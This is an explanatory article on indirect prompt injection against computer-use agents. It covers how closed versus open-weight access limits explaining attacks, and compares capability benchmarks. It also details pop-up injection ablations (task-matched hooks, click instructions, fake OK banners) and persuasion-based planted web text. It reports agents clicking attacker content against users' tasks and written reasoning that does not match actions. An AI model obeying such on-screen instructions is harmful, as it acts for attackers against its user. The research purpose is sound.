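# Closed and open-weight models in agent safety research: how the capability gap limits explanations of why attacks work

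## Background: computer-use agents, access to models, and three levels of explanation

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer much as a person does, through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A user gives it a task in ordinary language, such as renaming a browser profile or checking a flight's status, and the agent clicks and types until it has finished. Because the agent reads whatever appears on the screen, other people can try to steer it by placing text or images there. Researchers can count how often these attacks succeed, but explaining why is harder, and much of the difficulty comes from the kind of model inside the agent.

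The strongest computer-use agents run on closed models. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) private, and everyone else can use the model only through a product or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Anyone can download, run, inspect and alter the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even an auditor who can view a model's weights and source code typically cannot view its training data.

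### The agent loop

A computer-use agent is built around a model that takes in images and text and produces text. The model cannot press a key itself, so software called the harness captures the screen, passes the image to the model, carries out the action the model requests and reports the result. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for running its Claude models on a desktop, has the customer's program act as the harness. Claude requests an action, such as a left click at certain coordinates, and the program performs it in an isolated environment and sends back the result. This repeats until Claude stops requesting actions or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

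*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop software, puts the same loop in mathematical form. It treats a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step with an incomplete view of the world. At step t the computer is in a state sₜ, which includes every open file and hidden window. The agent receives only an observation oₜ, consisting of the user's instruction and some view of the screen, and chooses an action aₜ. The action moves the computer to a new state sₜ₊₁, which yields a new observation. The loop ends when the agent declares the task done or infeasible, or when it reaches the step limit (15 in the paper's experiments). A script then inspects the computer and assigns a score between 0 and 1.

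An agent can observe the interface through a screenshot, which shows the pixels a person would see, or through an accessibility tree, which is a structured text listing of the interface's buttons, fields and labels. Some agents receive both. A common variant, Set-of-Mark, adds numbered tags to the clickable elements in the screenshot so that the model can name a tag instead of estimating coordinates. The type of observation determines where an attack can enter, because an agent that receives only screenshots never reads a label hidden in the tree.

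The size of a "step" also varies more than the formalism implies. Anthropic lets Claude send a batch of actions in one response, and OpenAI recommends that developers have its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts that can each combine many clicks and keystrokes. Per-step rates from different harnesses may therefore not be comparable.

### Indirect prompt injection and attack success rate

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent acts for the attacker. The attacker needs neither direct contact with the agent nor access to the model. In the loop, the attacker controls part of oₜ but does not change the user's instruction. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* that when an agent reads screenshots, the rendered screen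 becomes an attack vector that text filters do not cover. They attribute the weakness partly to missing provenance, meaning that the agents they examined did not track where input came from. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in on-screen content even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the name on a Chrome profile. While the agent works, a pop-up appears that seems related to the task and has an "OK" button. Most people would ignore it and go on to the settings menu, but the agent clicks it. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) built their experiments in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* on this situation. The click had no consequences in their experiments because the harness only recorded it.

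The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials or steps in which the attacker's goal is met. The rate depends heavily on whether steps or tasks are counted. Zhang and colleagues define ASR as the share of steps with a pop-up present in which the agent clicks it. They also report a task-level rate, the share of tasks in which the agent clicks a pop-up at least once. In one condition, the step-level rate was 10.4% and the task-level rate was 44%. Neither rate determines the other. If each of 15 steps had carried an independent 10.4% chance of a click, about four tasks in five would have included one, so either the clicks were concentrated in particular tasks or many runs had fewer steps with a pop-up in view.

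### What each degree of access permits

How much an outsider can learn about such a click depends on how much of the system the developer opens. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrows a scale from software testing. Black-box access lets a researcher send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, and white-box access lets the researcher see and alter everything in the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) develops the same scale in more detail. Both papers apply the scale to audits, but it suits attack research equally well if we distinguish the finished product from the API.

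| Degree of access | What a researcher can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Product only | Put a test page in front of the finished agent and watch | The harness, the exact input to the model, the developer's filters |
| API with text output | Run a harness of one's own, control every screenshot, repeat a trial with one change | Probabilities and internal states |
| API with token probabilities or fine-tuning | Measure small shifts in the model's preferences, or retrain it and test it again | Most or all internal states |
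| Full weights | Read and change internal states during a run | Often the training data |

Someone who has access only to the product tests the model together with everything the company has added to it, including guardrails. Charnock and colleagues observe that the guardrails can hide what the model can do, and that usage limits can allow too few trials for a statistically sound result.

Researchers who use a model through an API avoid the company's harness but not always its filters. Anthropic runs classifiers over the screenshots that customers' programs return, and when one flags a possible injection, it steers Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. Customers can ask Anthropic to turn this off. Google's *Computer use* documentation lists screenshot scanning as an option that developers switch on, and Microsoft describes a check for malicious instructions in the image.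 An ASR measured through an API may therefore reflect both the model and a filter. Casper and colleagues count this among the basic limits of black-box work, because researchers cannot study the filter separately from the system it protects. The text output also does not always include the model's full reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues list as a separate item for developers to grant.

Token probabilities show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. If a pop-up raises the chance of a wrong click from 0.1% to 3%, a researcher who sees only the agent's actions might need a hundred or more trials to notice, whereas one who sees the probabilities could notice at once. This advantage shrinks if the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, because the probability of the click then depends on that reasoning. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples the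 researcher chooses, can test whether a little training removes the weakness and whether the repair holds against a new version of the attack. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues' table of techniques reserves it for white-box access and its near equivalents.

This middle ground is shrinking, at least at OpenAI. On July 2, 2026, organisations that had not recently run a fine-tuned model lost the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs, and active customers will lose it on January 6, 2027, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's schedule of service withdrawals. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quote an error message saying that probabilities are not available for reasoning models, although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. A forum thread is weak evidence, but OpenAI's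 *Create chat completion* reference page also says that support for such settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

With full weights, researchers can run the remaining analyses. *Beyond Release* (2025) names interpretability, the study of how a model computes its outputs, as research that often requires them. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider run any analysis on the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers and cannot be copied. Few outsiders get access like this. Charnock and colleagues report that even evaluators whom companies invite in before a release often receive only black-box access.

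### Three levels at which to explain an attack

"Why did the agent click?" can mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

At the input level, researchers try to find out which features of the screen mattered, such as a pop-up's wording, size, position or apparent link to the task. They do this by ablation, which means removing or replacing one feature, running the trial again and comparing the results. An API with text output is enough for this, because the researcher controls the screenshot. Ablation is rougher with a product, because the researcher can vary the web page but not what the harness does with it. The comparisons need care, since deleting a pop-up's text also changes how it looks. Zhang and colleagues included a blank pop-up among their conditions, which separates the effect of the words from that of an unexpected box on the screen. Casper and colleagues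 warn more broadly that many black-box methods for explaining single decisions fail to identify which input features caused the output.

A stage-level explanation identifies where in the loop the agent went wrong. Jones and colleagues divide the loop into perception, the merging of what the agent perceives with its task and memory, reasoning, action, and feedback. An agent may misread the pop-up as part of the application, read it correctly but decide that the task requires the click, or choose the right button but click in the wrong place. This level also requires at least the model's text output, preferably with its reasoning, but such a record can mislead. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent on an airline's website correctly wrote that it would click the "From" field, but the coordinates it then produced followed the pop-up. Someone reading only the stated thought would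 have concluded that the attack had failed.

The transcript in that case fits two explanations. The agent may have decided correctly, with the pop-up disturbing only its choice of coordinates, or its written thought may not have controlled the action at all. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to match the reasoning that produced them, so a stage-level diagnosis based on the agent's own words is a hypothesis. A researcher can probe it by asking the agent what the pop-up is before it acts, but adding the question changes the conditions of the run.

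An explanation at the internal level identifies which state inside the model caused the action. To find that state, a researcher has to read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing an output. The researcher also has to change them to see whether the click goes away, because reading alone shows only a correlation. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists activations, attention and embeddings among the things outsiders may need in order to understand why a model behaves as it does. In practice, this work requires full weights or de facto white-box access.

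Two agents may click the same pop-up for different reasons. One may not represent internally that the instruction came from the page rather than the user, while the other does but follows the instruction anyway. Asking the agents why they clicked may produce the same unreliable answer from both. Evidence from their internal states could distinguish the two cases, which matters because the first agent needs a better way to tell sources apart and the second needs training in how to act on a distinction it already makes. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about flattery. If no classifier could recover a user's political views from a model's internal states, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander to those views than any number of sample conversations.

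Internal explanations may also be more useful against attacks that nobody has tried yet. A finite set of trials can show that a weakness exists but not that none remains, whereas an account of the mechanism might predict behaviour across a class of inputs. Casper and colleagues make this argument but grant that thorough analysis of large models is still an unsolved problem. Black-box tests, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* stresses, give concrete evidence about the specific system under examination, which no study of a substitute model can do.

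### The limitation stated in 2024

Zhang and colleagues faced this trade-off. They tested five closed models: GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first limitation they list is that using only closed models "hinders a deeper understanding of why such an attack works". They explain that they chose closed models because open models performed poorly on the benchmarks for computer-use agents.

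The choice suited what they wanted to measure. An agent that cannot find the button its user wants may also miss the one the attacker wants, and a low ASR would then reflect a lack of skill rather than resistance to the attack. But the choice confined the study to the input level and, through the agents' written thoughts, part of the stage level. To study the rest, they encouraged later researchers to use more capable open models, citing UI-TARS and Aguvis, which were recent at the time. That advice assumes that open-weight agents can become capable enough for attacks on them to be informative, and that findings about their internals also hold for the closed models people use.

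## Capability benchmarks: how far open-weight agents trail closed ones

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues passed over open-weight agents as too weak. Open-weight agents have since improved so much that they come close to closed ones on OSWorld, the best-known benchmark for computer-use agents. They still fall well behind on newer and harder tests, where the gap is largest for the small models whose internals researchers can most easily examine.

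### What an OSWorld score measures

OSWorld's tasks run on a Linux desktop. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes them as simple and realistic, and gives the examples of adding page numbers to a document and exporting a spreadsheet as a CSV file. A script scores each task using only the result the agent leaves behind. For the export task, for instance, it can check the CSV file. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks, which researchers report as a success rate.

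*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking only the end result gives an agent that fails at the ninth stage of a task the same zero as one that fails at the first.

OSWorld figures from different years are only roughly comparable. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark changes over time, and in July 2025 Xie and colleagues released a repaired version called OSWorld-Verified. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the repairs dealt with outdated software, scoring errors and ambiguous instructions. Scores also depend on how many steps an agent is allowed. In the *OpenCUA* comparison, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet completed 31.2% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 43.9% with a limit of 50.

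Results on individual tasks vary more from run to run than overall scores do. *OpenCUA* tested one of its 7-billion-parameter models 16 times from nearly identical starting states, with randomness in the model's output turned off. A single run solved about 20% of the tasks, but 38.6% were solved in at least one of the 16 runs. Differences as small as the system date were enough to change the outcome. Yet the overall scores from three runs of its largest model were within about one point of their average.

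### The gap on OSWorld from 2024 to 2026

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) reports that people completed 72.36% of the tasks in the original 2024 evaluation, while the best model completed 12.24%. General-purpose open-weight models stayed near the bottom for some time. In the *OpenCUA* comparison, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached only 5.0%, even when allowed 100 steps.

Models trained specifically for computer use did much better. UI-TARS-72B-DPO, from one of the two model families that Zhang and colleagues recommended to later researchers, scored 27.1%, against 31.4% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. OpenCUA-72B then reached 45.0%, slightly above Claude 4 Sonnet's best result. The OSWorld team obtained the 45.0% score on its public evaluation service by averaging three runs with screenshots only and a limit of 100 steps. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% in the same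 comparison, 16.4 points above OpenCUA-72B.

Part of OpenCUA's ability came from closed models. The team had collected thousands of recordings of people using computers, but training on the recorded actions alone gave a success rate of only 4.4%. Results improved when the team added written reasoning, generated with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to each step. The team also trained the 72B version on 8,000 runs by an agent that used OpenAI's o3. An open-weight agent may therefore have learned behaviors from the closed agents it is supposed to stand in for, although this is little evidence of whether the two work alike internally.

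By August 2026 the best closed models had passed the human score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the OSWorld team's results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in a single run of up to 100 steps. The best system of any kind, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, reached 90.2%. Wang and colleagues write in *OSWorld-Pro* that open-weight models score above 80%. On these figures, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models is less than six points.

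It can be unclear whether a high score belongs to a model that anyone can download. Steel.dev's separate leaderboard ranks Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first among 23 systems, based on a result that Alibaba reported itself. Alibaba has published the weights of a related model, but its documentation describes that model as text-only, so Steel.dev does not count the result as open.

The small gap also partly reflects how easy OSWorld has become. Pillai and colleagues report that the best agent completes only 20.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. On three other benchmarks from 2026, the gap between the best closed and best open-weight agents is wider than on OSWorld.

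### Results on harder tests

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 tasks across 33 desktop applications. They gave each agent screenshots and a fresh desktop, then used code to check the state of the application. A task has about seven checks on average and counts as a success only if all pass. On 120 runs that people also judged, the code agreed with the human verdict 113 times, while an AI judge working from screenshots and the agent's written record agreed 95 times.

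OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first with 68.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 64.4%. The best open-weight agent was Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 58.8%. Kimi's reported OSWorld score was slightly higher than Claude's, at 73.1% against 72.5%, but it scored lower than Claude on the new tasks. The other open-weight agents scored between 5.7% and 32.3%.

One closed model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored only 16.4%. It had no built-in way to control a desktop in this set-up, so the researchers prompted it to write its actions in the format that Qwen models use. That workaround may explain its low score as much as the model's ability does.

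The 305 tasks in OSWorld-Pro are longer. They have 9.2 subgoals on average, which the agent has to complete in order, usually across several applications. Wang and colleagues ran each model once, at its highest reasoning setting, with OSWorld's published harness for that model and a limit of 250 turns. They then used GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, to judge from the full record of each run which subgoals the agent had completed. An agent passed a task if it completed every subgoal that human annotators considered feasible.

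The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, is an OpenAI model that also scored other OpenAI models, which could bias the results, but its scores put four Claude models above itself. Its labels for whether a subgoal was complete matched the human labels 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second human. One wrong label can change the result of a whole task, so differences of two or three points between models mean little.

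The gap between closed and open-weight models is much larger than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 77.7%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, scored 55.1%. All eight closed models did better than any open-weight one. Kimi K3 scored 39.3% and MiniMax M3 scored 28.9%, although MiniMax M3 scores 75.2% on OSWorld. Wang and colleagues found that MiniMax M3 often missed the button it was trying to click. Only 39.0% of its clicks advanced the current subgoal, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8.

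The gap depended on how familiar the desktop was. The best closed model led the best open-weight model by 15.4 points on tasks with less common applications and by 45.6 points on tasks with different Linux distributions and desktop interfaces. Wang and colleagues suggest that training data contain few examples of these systems because companies have little commercial reason to cover them. Most of the data come from Ubuntu with its standard desktop, which is also what OSWorld uses.

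*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Windows, macOS, Ubuntu, iOS, Android and the web, with 48 tasks on each, plus 12 tasks that combine a desktop and a phone. Agents saw the current screenshot and their three most recent steps. They could take up to 300 steps on most tasks and up to 650 on the combined ones. Scripts then checked the files and records they left. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 68.5% across the seven groups of tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model, averaged 30.4%. The gap was smallest on Ubuntu, at 27 points, and was almost 44 points on Windows.

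The table gives the success rate, in per cent, of every open-weight agent in the three studies. The OSWorld column contains scores that Wei and colleagues or Wang and colleagues cite for the same model. A dash means the studies give no result.

| Model | Parameters | OSWorld | OpenComputer | OSWorld-Pro | OS-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | – | – | 39.3 | 22.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | – | 73.1 | 58.8 | – | – |
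| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | – | – | – | 23.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 75.2 | – | 28.9 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | – | – | – | 30.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 125 billion | – | – | 55.1 | – |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 122 billion | – | – | 16.7 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | – | – | 32.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 27 billion | – | – | 10.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 27 billion | 56.2 | 32.3 | – | – |
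| Qwen 3.8 9B | 9 billion | – | – | – | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 billion | 41.8 | 7.8 | – | – |
| EvoCUA-8B | 8 billion | 46.1 | 10.9 | – | – |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 8 billion | 52.3 | 5.7 | – | – |

Shen and colleagues also tested Qwen 3.8 Max, which averaged 13.1%. It is not in the table because of the doubt about its weights.

Some of the lowest OS-Omni scores are hard to explain by lack of skill alone. Qwen 3.8 27B completed about a third of the tasks in OSWorld-Pro, which also runs on Linux, but none of the 48 Linux tasks in OS-Omni. Qwen 3.8 Max, which leads Steel.dev's list, completed only 6.3% of them. OS-Omni has long tasks and strict scoring, but it also uses a different harness. For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues used the harness written for each model. For OS-Omni, Shen and colleagues gave all models on a platform the same instructions and a short history, and a model trained on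 another format may do badly with these. The 38-point gap between the best closed and open-weight agents may therefore be partly due to the harness.

### The second gap, between large and small open-weight models

The next table compares the best open-weight agents with closed ones, and separately with the models whose internals researchers can realistically examine. Attack researchers need both comparisons. The OSWorld-Verified row uses the 2025 *OpenCUA* results with a limit of 100 steps.

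| Test | Best closed | Best open-weight, any size | Best with 27–32 billion parameters | Best with 7–9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (2025) | 61.4 | 45.0 | 34.8 | 26.6 |
| OpenComputer | 68.3 | 58.8 | 32.3 | 10.9 |
| OSWorld-Pro | 77.7 | 55.1 | 32.1 | – |
| OS-Omni | 68.5 | 30.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

On OpenComputer, the open-weight Kimi-K2.6 is only 9.5 points behind GPT-5.4, but the best 8-billion-parameter agent is another 47.9 points behind Kimi. Researchers who study an 8-billion-parameter model are therefore studying a far weaker agent than the open-weight ones that have almost caught up with closed models.

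OSWorld scores can hide how far open-weight agents trail closed ones. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B has a reported score of 52.3% on OSWorld, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.4, but on OpenComputer it completed only 5.7% of the tasks while GPT-5.4 completed 68.3%. EvoCUA-8B fell from 46.1% on OSWorld to 10.9% on OpenComputer. It scored below GUI-OWL on OSWorld but above it on OpenComputer, so the OSWorld scores did not predict which of the two small agents would do better on the new tasks.

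Wei and colleagues conclude that these models generalise poorly from one benchmark to another, but their results do not show why. The small agents may have learned skills specific to OSWorld's applications, or they may struggle with longer tasks on which every check has to pass. They often got part of a task right but failed to finish it. GUI-OWL passed 27.8% of the individual checks, and EvoCUA passed 38.1%.

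Qwen 3.8 27B scored higher on OSWorld-Pro than MiniMax M3, which has almost 16 times as many parameters. It also scored three times as high as Qwen 3.6 27B, an earlier model of the same size. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training methods can matter more than parameter count. A researcher who can only run a 27-billion-parameter model therefore has a much more capable one to study than before.

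### Why white-box work stays with small models

White-box researchers have to run the model themselves, so its weights must fit in the memory of their graphics processors (GPUs). At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × 2 bytes

The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB of memory, and those of a model with 27 billion take up 54 GB. Either model fits on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU that usually has 80 GB. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights alone take up 5.6 TB, which would fill 70 such GPUs.

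Wei and colleagues used Moonshot's API for Kimi-K2.6, their strongest open-weight agent, and ran the other open-source models on two H100s. They therefore could not inspect Kimi-K2.6's internals in their experiment, although anyone may download its weights.

Storing the weights at four bits instead of 16 would reduce the memory Kimi K3 needs to about 1.4 TB, or 18 GPUs. It would also slightly change the numbers inside the model, which is awkward when researchers are studying those numbers. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters process each piece of text. This reduces computation, but all the weights normally still have to be in memory because the next piece may need different ones.

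Reading a model's internal states takes even more memory. Suppose a few screenshots and the text around them come to 10,000 tokens (the units in which a model processes its input), and the model has 60 layers with 5,000 numbers per token in each. Saving one set of these states at two bytes per number takes 10,000 × 60 × 5,000 × 2 bytes, or 6 GB, for one agent step. A run of 50 such steps would produce 300 GB.

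The experiments also require many runs. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an internal state in one run with the corresponding state from another and checks whether the agent's action changes. Testing 20 regions of the screen at each of 60 layers would take 1,200 partial runs of the model for one decision, and a convincing result requires testing many decisions. A university group can afford this with a small model, but even a modest study becomes a large engineering project when the model occupies 70 GPUs.

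Researchers could study some models between these extremes with more effort. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, the best open-weight model on OSWorld-Pro, has 125 billion parameters and needs 250 GB of memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, which leaves room for the saved states of many steps. Memory therefore does not rule out white-box work on this model, although smaller models are cheaper and more convenient.

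### Lag in months and gap in points

People often express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed one. OSWorld results allow a rough estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 61.4%. Kimi-K2.6, available in May 2026, has a reported score of 73.1%. Open-weight agents therefore took at most about eight months to pass Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this test.

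The same calculation is impossible for OSWorld-Pro, because every closed model that Wang and colleagues tested did better than the best open-weight one. They would have to test older closed models to find one that open-weight models have matched.

A lag and a gap can move separately. Let f(t) be the best closed score at time t, and suppose that open-weight models follow the same path L months later. The gap in points is then

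g(t) = f(t) − f(t − L)

If the lag is six months and closed models gain four points a month, the gap is 24 points. Once closed models approach the top of the scale and gain only one point a month, the gap falls to six points, although open-weight models are still six months behind. This may explain part of the narrowing on OSWorld. For the same reason, a new and harder test can show a large gap even if the lag has not grown.

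The time lag between closed and open-weight models helps researchers estimate when an open-weight agent might match today's closed agents. For a study that starts now, the current gap on the relevant tasks matters more, because it indicates whether the available open-weight agent can do the work during which the attack takes place. A lag measured on general knowledge, programming or cybersecurity tests may not apply to computer use at all. MiniMax M3's results show how much the gap can vary even between two desktop benchmarks.

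### Does the 2024 reason still hold?

OpenCUA-7B, an open-weight model that needs only 14 GB of memory, appears to be at least as capable as the leading closed agents of 2024. With a limit of 15 steps, it completed 24.3% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, while the best model in the original OSWorld evaluation completed 12.24% with the same limit. The comparison is inexact because OSWorld-Verified is a repaired version of the benchmark. Researchers could repeat the pop-up experiments on a model like this and examine its internals.

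Closed agents have also improved, however, and explaining attacks on the strongest of them requires a comparison with open-weight agents of similar capability. The largest open-weight models come fairly close on ordinary Linux tasks, but they are much weaker on Windows, on phones and in long tasks that involve several applications. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters have trouble finishing even moderately demanding desktop work. The old objection that open-weight agents are too weak to stand in for closed ones therefore still applies to studies in those settings.

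How much the capability gap matters depends on the attack. Clicking a pop-up takes one action, whereas finding a file and sending it to someone takes many. In OSWorld-Pro, 80.0% of Qwen 3.8 27B's steps towards feasible subgoals made progress, compared with 78.9% for GPT-5.6-Sol, but Qwen completed only 54.9% of the feasible subgoals, while GPT-5.6-Sol completed 93.1%. The step figures somewhat favour Qwen, because an agent that fails early never reaches the later parts of a task. Even so, a 27-billion-parameter model may be good enough for studying a single mistaken click but too weak for studying an attack that needs a long series of correct actions.

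An OSWorld score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model whose internals will be studied. It would be safer to first test the model on the study's tasks and harness without any attack, and keep only the tasks it completes reliably. Otherwise an attack may fail simply because the agent wasn't capable of carrying it out.

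## Experiments that vary the attack on closed agents

Researchers without access to a model's internals can still run ablations on the attack. The 2024 pop-up study is a good example because it tested the parts of one attack separately. Its agents were much weaker than today's, so its success rates are now mainly of historical interest.

### The pop-up experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their five closed models on 50 easy OSWorld tasks, with a limit of 15 steps, and on 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, with a limit of 30 steps. On OSWorld, they tested each model both as a screenshot agent and as a tagged-screenshot agent, which received Set-of-Mark tags and the accessibility tree. On VisualWebArena, they tested only tagged-screenshot agents.

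The harness added a pop-up to the agent's view at every step where the screen had enough free space. The step-level attack success rate averaged 86% across the 15 combinations of model and set-up. It ranged from 62.1% for GPT-4o on VisualWebArena to 100% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a screenshot agent.

Each pop-up had up to four components. A hook of a few words, by default a summary of the user's request, was meant to catch the agent's attention. An instruction gave the agent a place to click, and a banner imitated an "OK" button. For agents that read the accessibility tree, a text description repeated the hook and the instruction. This default version assumes that the attacker knows the user's request and the pop-up's exact position, which a real attacker often would not.

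Zhang and colleagues then changed one component at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo for OSWorld and GPT-4o for VisualWebArena. They also tried a blank pop-up, a smaller pop-up and two warnings in the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a task). The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Condition | OSWorld, screenshot | OSWorld, tagged | VisualWebArena, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
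| Default pop-up | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
| Hook: virus alert | 90.0 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| Hook: a guess at the user's request | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |
| Instruction: "click here" | 11.3 | 72.8 | 58.4 |
| Instruction: a random target | 11.8 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Banner: "advertisement" | 66.5 | 77.9 | over 55 |
| Text description: empty | – | 68.1 | 42.9 |
| No text at all | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Half the size | 87.4 | 90.1 | 60.0 |
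| Warning to ignore pop-ups | 95.9 | 93.4 | 60.3 |
| Warning to ignore pop-ups and on-screen clicking instructions | 52.0 | 72.3 | 60.2 |

The two OSWorld columns use the same model and tasks, so comparing them shows fairly directly what the tags and the accessibility tree change. On OSWorld, the virus alert lowered ASR by only 3.3 points for screenshot agents and by 33.5 points for the tagged agent. It lowered ASR by 61 points for tagged agents on VisualWebArena, but that column also differs in its model, its tasks and its default instruction, which names a tag instead of coordinates. Comparing it with the OSWorld screenshot agents therefore mixes the effects of all these differences.

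Small differences in the table are weak evidence of a real effect, because each condition has at most 750 steps (50 tasks of up to 15 steps each). Steps within a task are also not independent, since an agent that clicks once often gets stuck and clicks again.

### What the ablations support

The pop-up attack depended mostly on its text. A blank pop-up attracted almost no clicks, while one half the size with its text intact worked nearly as well as the full-size version.

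The hook worked best when it matched the user's request. When a language model had to infer the request from the screen, the attack success rate (ASR) fell in all three set-ups. An attacker who did not know the task would therefore do worse, although the screenshot agent still clicked in more than half of the steps.

"Click here" was much less effective against the screenshot agent (11.3%) than against the tagged one. Zhang and colleagues explain that the screenshot agent had trouble locating the pop-up, whereas the tagged agent only had to name the pop-up's tag. The low figure therefore probably reflects inaccurate clicking more than caution.

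The results with random targets show a weakness in ASR, which counted only clicks on the pop-up. Few clicks landed there, but the agents still did badly at their tasks. GPT-4 Turbo as a screenshot agent completed 2% of them, the same as under the default attack. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o completed 34.7%, compared with 63.9% without an attack and 45.8% under the default one. The agents probably clicked wherever the instruction pointed, but ASR counted these cases as failed attacks.

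Results for the remaining components suggest that the screenshot and tagged agents relied on different evidence. An "advertisement" banner lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 26.8 points against the screenshot agent but by 13.9 against the tagged one. Emptying the text description, which only tagged agents could read, lowered ASR by 23.7 points on OSWorld and 19.2 on VisualWebArena.

Closed models were stronger than open-weight ones in 2024, but the agents in these experiments were still poor at using computers. Without any attack, the five screenshot agents completed 3 to 11 of the 50 selected OSWorld tasks (6% to 22%), and the tagged agents completed 6% to 58% of the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues had chosen these tasks because agents had completed them in earlier runs, but those runs used a more random setting.

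An agent that cannot find the next button may follow the coordinates printed in a pop-up because it can't identify a better action. Zhang and colleagues' notes on failed attacks are consistent with this explanation. The agents tended to ignore the pop-up when the screen offered a more obvious next action, or when the task named a familiar tool such as the terminal. A more capable agent might therefore click pop-ups less often. It might also be easier to attack in one respect, since it could find the pop-up from the words "click here" without needing coordinates.

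### Similar experiments on later agents

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to newer models. The researchers planted text in copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn. Each text paired one of seven principles of human persuasion with one of five methods already known to manipulate language models. Testing every pairing on 18 tasks gave 630 trials per model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the planted button or link. The attack success rate (ASR) was 13% for GPT-5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

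These rates do not show how much agents have improved since 2024, because Korgul and colleagues count trials instead of steps and use a different attack. The effects of the attack's components are easier to compare. Mentioning the user's task in the planted text raised ASR up to nearly sixfold, which agrees with the pop-up study's result for the hook. Buttons were more than three times as effective as links, and their appearance cannot explain the difference because the agents read only the accessibility tree.

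The choice of persuasion principle mattered less. Across the six models tested, appeals to what other people do accounted for 18.1% of successful attacks and appeals to shared identity for 10.4%. An equal split among the seven principles would give each 14.3%.

Whether extra text protects an agent depends on the type of deceptive design. In *SusBench* (2025), a benchmark of such designs, OpenAI's and Anthropic's screenshot-only agents did worse on pop-up advertisements than agents built with Browser Use, a framework that also gives the model parts of the page's HTML. The HTML helped with close buttons that were hard to see. The screenshot-only agents did better on disguised advertisements, with a difference of almost 40% in avoidance rates. In one example, the framework labelled the disguised button but left out the word "Advertisement" above it. The agents also differed in framework and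 sometimes in model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the HTML.

### Where results turn into conjecture

The virus alert had a weaker effect on tagged agents, which also read it as text in the accessibility tree. Zhang and colleagues "assume" that text-based safety training kept these agents away from the alert. They say the screenshot agent tended to click on the alert to try to resolve it before returning to the user's task.

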